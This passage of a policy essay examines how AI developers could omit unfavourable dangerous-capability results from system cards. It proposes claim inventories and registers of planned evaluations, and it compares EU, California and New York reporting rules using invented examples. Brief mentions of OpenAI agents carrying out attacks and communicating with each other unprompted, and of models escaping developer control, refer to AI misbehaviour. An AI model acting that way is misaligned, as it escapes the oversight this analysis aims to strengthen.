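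Vishwarupe and colleagues take roughly that milder approach in their proposal for a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would file a claim inventory, which lists each safety claim in the paper, its scope, the evidence needed to check it and the main sources of uncertainty. They would also assign each claim to one of three disclosure tiers, and the tier limits how much the claim can support. The invented example in the proposal concerns a model called Frontier-7B:

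| Claim | Tier | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| The model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 private weapons-related prompts | Controlled: a confidential panel or approved auditors see the evidence | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Safety training raises refusals on a public test from 71% to 94% | Public: anyone can rerun the test | An ordinary empirical conclusion |
| Ninety days of monitoring suggest no escalation of incidents | Restricted: no outsider sees the evidence | Background only |

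The invented paper must also state the scope of its first claim. It discloses that the model had no scaffold and that the AI judge's error rate was not estimated. A reader who saw only "below the threshold" would not know that the elicitation was weak.

The conference could reject a paper or request revisions if its authors misuse the tiers. A company could adopt the same format for its system card, but nobody would have the power to reject the card. Vishwarupe and colleagues also consider the objection that stricter rules would drive companies to publish elsewhere. They reply that if a company can't show its evidence even to a confidential panel, readers have learned something about the claim. But a company that publishes on its own website loses little by ignoring the conference's rules.

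### Why a checklist misses unreported tests

These proposals cover only the tests and claims that a developer chooses to report. A developer that runs six tests and reports four could describe those four in full, justify every assumption behind them and list every claim that depends on them without disclosing the other two.

A developer can even score better on a checklist by leaving out a test. If five tests each meet 18 of 20 criteria and a sixth meets 8, readers who average the scores get 16.3, or 18 if the developer omits the sixth.

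STREAM mostly covers the tests that developers report, but it also asks them to describe other important evidence and to say whether they told the public or a credible third party in advance what would change their conclusion. In one sample answer, a company says it tested 12 threat scenarios that it can't report in detail. But the developer decides which evidence is important enough to mention, so it may leave out the test a reader would most like to see.

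Databases of published results have the same limit. The EvalEval Coalition, the research community behind Evaluation Cards, takes a blank field to mean that the developer made no claim. In a register of planned tests, a missing result would mean that the developer owed readers either the result or an explanation. In terms of Dye's model, the register would reduce readers' doubt about whether a result exists.

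Medicine and psychology already use registers. According to Vaccaro, the American register of clinical trials, launched in 2000, has more than half a million entries, and a general register for research plans has more than 100,000. Early evidence suggests that preregistered psychology studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, though this may be partly because more careful researchers are more likely to register. If registration itself causes the difference, a register of AI evaluations should bring more high scores on dangerous-capability tests to light, because AI developers hope for low scores on these tests, while psychologists usually hope for positive results.

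### How a register would work

Vaccaro has written a preregistration template for behavioural experiments on AI agents. A register for dangerous-capability tests could combine it with the use of trusted third parties that McCaslin and colleagues recommend:

1. Before testing, the developer files an entry with an outside body, which dates it. The developer confirms that it has no results yet and describes any pilot tests.
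2. It names the exact model version, the safeguards in force and the settings, including tools, scaffold, reasoning effort, token budget and number of attempts.
3. It states which score it will report, how it will treat refusals and crashed runs, and what score would change its view of the risk.
4. If the plan changes, the developer adds a dated note explaining why. The original text stays visible.
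5. By the release date, it adds the result or a reason for having none, such as a broken test environment.
6. If the details are dangerous, the developer gives the full entry to a government institute and publishes only a number, a date and a broad subject. It can also publish a hash, a short code computed from the text, so that anyone who later sees the text can check that nobody has altered it.
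7. In the system card, the developer prints the entry number beside each result and lists the entries that have no result.

Anyone can then compare the register with the card:

| Register | System card | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Planned test | Result obtained as planned | The developer did not choose the version, settings or analysis after seeing the score |
| Planned test | No result and no reason | The developer is withholding a result or neglecting the register |
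| Planned test | Result for another version or setting | The change may have lowered the score, so the developer should explain it |
| No entry | Reassuring result | The developer may have picked it from several |
| No entry | No result | Nothing, because the test is still invisible |

Suppose a developer uses such a register for a new test of whether its model can help design toxins. On 2 March it files entry 14. The test has 80 short-answer questions, and the developer will ask each one ten times and grade the most common answer. It will test the 20 February checkpoint with web access and without refusals. Experienced chemists average 50%, so the developer writes that if the model scores 50% or more, it will treat the model as dangerous until further tests show otherwise. A government institute receives the full entry, while the public sees only "14, chemical, 2 March".

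A week later, training produces a stronger checkpoint. The developer adds a note to the entry and tests the new checkpoint instead. The model answers 45 of the 80 questions correctly, or 56%. The team expected a lower score, so it rechecks the answer key for those 45 questions and finds 12 that look doubtful. Without them, the score is 33 out of 68, or 49%, just below the threshold.

Without a register, the developer could report a score of 49% and say that the model falls short of expert chemists, or leave the test out. Because of entry 14, readers expect the score for all 80 questions. The developer can add the lower figure and explain it, but the institute can check whether the team examined only the answers the model got right. If the team also rechecked the other 35 questions and removed six as doubtful, the score would be 33 out of 62, or 53%, which is above the threshold again.

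If the developer leaves the test out of the card, entry 14 remains open on release day, and a journalist can ask about the test without knowing what it contained. This works only if the developer registered the test. To catch unregistered tests, someone would need the right to inspect the developer's computing logs, where the 800 answers from this test would probably have left a trace.

### Cheap tests, early pilots and changing plans

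Some economists doubt that registration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because it no longer limits how many configurations researchers try. She points out that reanalysing published studies also costs almost nothing, yet registers for such reviews now have wide support.

A developer that ran 20 automated benchmarks on a new checkpoint every week for 12 weeks would have 240 results, and writing a separate entry for each would waste time. One entry could cover the whole series if the developer named the benchmarks, described how it would choose the checkpoints and promised to report every result. Vaccaro asks for the same commitment when researchers check whether a finding holds across several models. Results from all three planned models are much better evidence than results from three of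 six tested models. Expert studies can each have their own entry, because a short entry adds little to a week of biologists' time.

Vaccaro argues that publishing the code, sometimes offered as an alternative to registration, lets others repeat the final experiment but reveals nothing about the versions the researcher abandoned. Developers also often can't publish the questions used to test weapons knowledge.

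Pilot tests are a more serious problem. A developer could run the toxin test privately, see a score of 56%, and then register the test with a threshold of 60%. Vaccaro's template includes questions about how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand and whether the results influenced the plan. She accepts that researchers can lie but argues that a dated record makes lying riskier. An AI developer may have far more to gain from lying than a psychologist does, so this protection is probably weaker for system cards.

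Developers could set thresholds before the new model exists, using human scores or an earlier model's results, so that a pilot on the new model could not influence them. An outside body could also run the registered test, so that the developer could not quietly drop the result. The AAIMES Network already suggests that impartial bodies hold back some test questions to check whether models have seen the others in training. Those bodies could also use the held-back questions for the registered test.

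A third complaint is that development moves too fast for fixed plans. Checkpoints change weekly, and testers find unexpected faults, such as the revealing variable name in one of OpenAI's biological tests. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers can register decision rules, such as switching to harder questions if the model scores above 90%, and can depart from the plan if they disclose and justify the change. McCaslin and colleagues likewise let developers revise how they interpret a result, and Reed and colleagues don't regard a registered set of warning signs as a binding promise.

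A long list of changes could hide the original plan, but readers can at least look for a pattern in them. If nine of ten changes lower a danger score, the developer probably checked alarming results more carefully than reassuring ones.

Registration also doesn't stop testers from exploring. Unplanned discoveries can be valuable, as when OpenAI noticed that its agents communicated with one another without being asked to. Testers can report such a discovery as exploratory and then register a follow-up test to measure how often it happens.

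### Whether a duty to report discourages testing

A developer that must publish every result may avoid testing, as Polinsky and Shavell found for product risks. A register could make this worse by letting developers prove that they have no results. Without a register, readers suspect that a developer with no published results is hiding some, which gives the developer a reason to test.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. As in the earlier example based on Dye's model, suppose safety is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and readers think there is an 80% chance that a developer has a result. They then assume a safety level of about 0.31 if it says nothing. Suppose also that a developer has to add safeguards costing $10 million whenever readers put its model below 0.4. Ignoring the cost of the test itself, the expected costs are:

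| Rule | Developer tests | Developer does not test |
|---|---|---|
| No register; reporting is voluntary | $4 million | $10 million |
| Complete register; the developer must report any result | $4 million | $0 |
| Complete register; untested models also need the safeguards | $4 million | $10 million |

A developer that tests has a 40% chance of a result below 0.4, so its expected cost is 40% of $10 million, or $4 million. Without a register, readers suspect a developer that does not test of hiding a bad result, and it pays the full $10 million, so testing is cheaper. With a complete register, readers can see that it ran no test and assume the average safety of 0.5, so it pays nothing and has no reason to test. If untested models also need the safeguards, testing is worth up to $6 million to the developer.

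The figures are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact amounts. Rules that require developers to report results should also require them to test their models, or should treat untested models as dangerous. OpenAI did something similar when it treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology as a precaution. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal has the same effect, because a developer without a justified evaluation could not cite one to argue that its model is safe.

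A duty to test must also specify what counts as a test. Otherwise a developer could satisfy it with weak elicitation and honestly report a low score. Public entries in the register help because outsiders can see the planned settings and object before launch.

Any required list of evaluations will miss some dangers, and a developer that suspects one of these would still have a reason not to test for it. Developers could be allowed to report such exploratory tests to a government institute in confidence, without automatically having to add safeguards. The public would learn of some problems later, or never, but someone outside the company would know about them.

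By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, strict liability would also remove the incentive to stay ignorant, but it is less promising for AI because harm may be hard to trace to one model. A company's own safety framework is not enough, because the company can rewrite it. A duty to test and report would be much harder to escape if a government imposed it.

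## What the law requires developers to report

The European Union and California already require some reporting. A company that sells one of the most capable models in the EU must be able to show regulators how it tested the model, but most of that evidence is not made public. California requires a public report but accepts a summary. Neither requires a company to list the evaluations it planned.

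### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the most capable ones, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, and document those tests. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

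Article 55 does not specify what a report on the tests should contain. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies that detail in its chapter on safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Other companies must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission has also said that, for signatories, it will focus on whether they follow the Code.

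The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that Meta declined to sign and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

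### What a Model Report contains

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The report has to contain, among other things:

- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
- the results of every evaluation relevant to systemic risk, with an account of how the company ran and scored it and elicited the model's abilities;
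- comparisons with human scores where they exist, and between model versions and test settings;
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited;
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the access and resources that in-house and outside testers had, and any available reports by the outside testers.

The Code's most important clause for selective disclosure commits signatories to reporting "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", so a signatory that runs six relevant tests and reports four has broken its commitment. But the company makes the first judgement about what is relevant, and the clause covers only results, so a company that cancels a planned test before it produces any has nothing to report from it. The Code defines "model" to include the most advanced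 versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. A company therefore can't report only on its safest version, though an early checkpoint that few people ever used may fall outside the definition.

The elicitation standard would rule out most of the weak configurations that can make a model look safe. Testers must do at least as much to bring out the model's abilities as the attackers they are worried about could, and must test with tools and scaffolds that match those customers are expected to use. For a company that sells a Pro setting, this should include the extra computation that setting uses. Companies must describe their elicitation to the AI Office, including settings such as reasoning effort, which OpenAI's public card for GPT-5.5 left out.

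Random samples let the AI Office check some of the scoring, because the company can't pick the most flattering answers. Five are too few to reliably reveal rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 10% of its answers, the chance that at least one of five samples shows it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If it does so in 1% of answers, the chance is about 5%, and the AI Office would need about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The Code partly addresses this by also requiring the company to hand over any individual runs that materially affect the understanding of a risk, and by letting the AI Office ask for more random samples.

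Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless they search early and find none or the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed. Under the Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

### Deadlines, updates and the public version

Developers must send the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. Under the Act, a model goes on the market when a company first supplies it in the EU as part of its business, even for free. Calling a release "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro before these duties began, would therefore make little difference if the public could use the model.

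If the AI Office thinks a signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim version without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, but that version need not include the evaluation results. Google published its dangerous-capability results for Gemini 2.5 Pro 34 days after release, which would have been too late even with the extension.

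A signatory must update the report when something materially undermines the report's justification. Examples in the Code include further training, new tools, more computation per answer and a serious incident. If the signatory changes the model deliberately, it must finish the update before customers get the new version. It must also send an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update must include a log of what changed and why.

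The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and must keep it confidential. A signatory publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. It may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards, and it does not have to mark where it removed them.

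Under the Code, some models need no public summary. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed if the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk, and there is no other reason to expect more risk. OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it was "not a frontier model" resembles this exception, but a company using the exception would still have to justify it in a report to the AI Office.

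### The Commission's first enforcement steps

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

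The AI Office began by sending companies written questions, first on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Another set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on sale. Each request must include a warning that the company can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

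When asked on 11 September about the attacks by OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

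Euronews may have used "investigating" to mean requests for information, which are less formal than an investigation. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, while the AI Office was still analysing their first replies. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, later said that requests for information always come first and that investigations are also possible.

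The new questions were about how many incidents had happened, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She did not mention any question about evaluation results missing from a Model Report. The Commission is using its powers mainly on incidents that had already become known, and it has not yet publicly tested the "all results" clause.

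### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the demanding duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. An analysis for a California Assembly committee describes the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. It replaced a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed.

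California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every covered developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic information such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its safety framework. A system card can serve as the transparency report.

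The law also requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. The developer can still rewrite its thresholds, as long as it discloses the change. The framework describes how the developer decides whether a modified model needs a new report, so the developer has some say over whether a change like adding a Pro setting requires one.

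"Deploying" means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A trial with fifty testers would probably fall under this exception, but it would be hard to argue that a free release to hundreds of millions of people does, even if the company also wanted their feedback.

SB 53 bans developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bans large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

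A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This is stricter than the EU's rule for public summaries. However, a developer that leaves a test out of a summary hasn't redacted anything, so it may not have to describe the omission.

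The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, from a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or from a model escaping the control of its developer or user. Help for a human hacker who stays in charge of the attack doesn't fit the second category. The EU's Code covers such help because it counts lowering the barriers to large-scale cyberattacks as a systemic risk.

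Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The penalty for a large developer is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be $600 million.

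### New York, Illinois and federal law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to publish information about their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements.

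Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028. An auditor could catch omissions that a reader of the card can't, but only if the auditor is allowed to see the developer's test records. An auditor who only checks that each required document exists would miss any test the documents omit.

Federal law could override any of these state rules, and under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where that happens. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Some critics oppose adopting California's law as a national standard. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

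| | EU AI Act with the Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk; the Model Report commitments apply to signatories | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Large developers |
| What they report | All relevant results, elicitation and samples; a high-level summary where necessary | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments and their results | Safety protocols; safety incidents |
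| To whom | Full report to the AI Office; summary to the public | The public; internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | The public; the state |
| When | By market release, with up to 15 business days' delay; updates at least every six months for top models | At or before deployment | Incidents within 72 hours |
| List of planned evaluations | Not required | Not required | Not among the announced duties |
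| Evaluations run but left out of the card | The AI Office must receive relevant results | No list, but the card must not mislead | No list among the announced duties; false statements are punishable |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Companies can meet the European and Californian duties with one policy. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) covers both for an imaginary developer, which reassesses its most capable models every six months, as the Code requires.

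### A card that omits one bad result

Suppose a large developer that has signed the Code runs six chemical and biological tests on a new model. On five, the model scores below human experts. On the sixth, a new test of toxin design, it scores 56%, while experienced chemists average 50%. The developer publishes a system card that describes the first five tests and concludes, "Our evaluations found no sign of expert-level ability in chemical weapons."

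If the developer also leaves the sixth result out of its Model Report, it breaks the "all results" commitment. It would struggle to call the test irrelevant, since the Code names chemical attacks as a systemic risk. The developer can no longer rely on the Code to show that it meets Article 55 of the Act, though breaking the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act. If the AI Office asked for a list of all chemical tests and the developer again left this one out, the developer could be fined for an incomplete answer.

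The developer has kept the "all results" commitment if it gives the result to the AI Office, even if it omits the result from the card. The public version needs only high-level descriptions. The Code has no separate ban on misleading the public and does not provide for the AI Office to correct the card, though one could argue that "no sign" is not an honest description of results that include 56%.

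California's law is more useful here because it applies to the published sentence. The claim of "no sign" is false, given the sixth test, and it concerns a catastrophic risk. The developer could answer that it sincerely doubted the test's answer key. That defence would be plausible if the developer had rechecked all the answers, but much weaker if it had rechecked only the ones the model got right.

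The case becomes uncertain if the card is worded more carefully. It might say, "On the five tests below, the model scored lower than experts. We judge that it has not reached our threshold," and both sentences could be true. The Attorney General might argue that the card as a whole is misleading, or that a summary of results is inadequate without the worst one. But SB 53 doesn't define a summary or require one entry per test. If the toxin test was an informal experiment outside the developer's framework, the duty to summarise assessments would not cover it.

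If the sixth test had measured how much the model helps human hackers, the EU's Code would probably cover its result, but California's definition of catastrophic risk would not. If the developer had planned the toxin test but cancelled it before running it, neither set of rules would require the card to mention it.

A non-signatory would not be bound by the "all results" commitment. It would still have to document its testing under Article 55 and answer the AI Office's questions. An official might therefore discover omitted results, but only by asking about them.

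When an unreported test has left no public trace, an employee with whistleblower protection may be the most realistic way for a regulator to learn of it. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched its own whistleblower and complaint tools.

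### Summaries or full results

A summary is easier to read. A bad result can be hidden almost as well in a card with seventy figures as in a short one, because few officials or customers will find it. Summaries also keep dangerous details out of public documents and cost smaller companies less. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail even to the AI Office. A law that prescribed every figure would also become outdated quickly, and companies would keep running the prescribed tests after they had stopped being informative.

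None of these reasons justifies letting the developer choose which tests the summary mentions. A table with one line per test would still be a summary, and a signatory already has to collect the same results for the AI Office.

### Regulators or the public

Regulators can receive details that are too dangerous to publish. They can compare companies that use different formats, demand more samples, or run their own tests. Companies may be more candid in private, and the Code encourages candor by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Confidential reporting may also make developers less reluctant to test, because an alarming result drives away fewer customers if only an agency learns of it.

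But when reports are confidential, the public has to trust that the regulator is paying attention. Virkkunen's admission that Brussels learned of some incidents from the press shows that regulators also depend on journalists and outside researchers, who can help only if developers publish information. Confidential reports also do little for people deciding whether to use a model. If they know that a regulator holds the full results, they may trust the public card more, even though nobody has told them that it matches those results.

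Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes a confidential US federal framework for deciding which frontier models companies can release. After the group Protect Democracy sued for its contents, the government released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. The group's lead counsel argues that such secrecy invites corruption and avoidable mistakes. When both the tests and the criteria are secret, outsiders can't judge whether the government chose the right tests, let alone whether a company left out results.

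The White House Accord, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, adds little public disclosure. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company would not break the law merely by breaching it, for example by hiding a bad result from its auditor.

A regulator could keep dangerous material private and still help the public detect omissions. The AI Office could publish the number of evaluations in each Model Report by area of risk, or confirm that a company's public summary fairly reflects the full results. If it reported six chemical and biological tests for the invented model above, a reader who found only five in the card could ask about the sixth.
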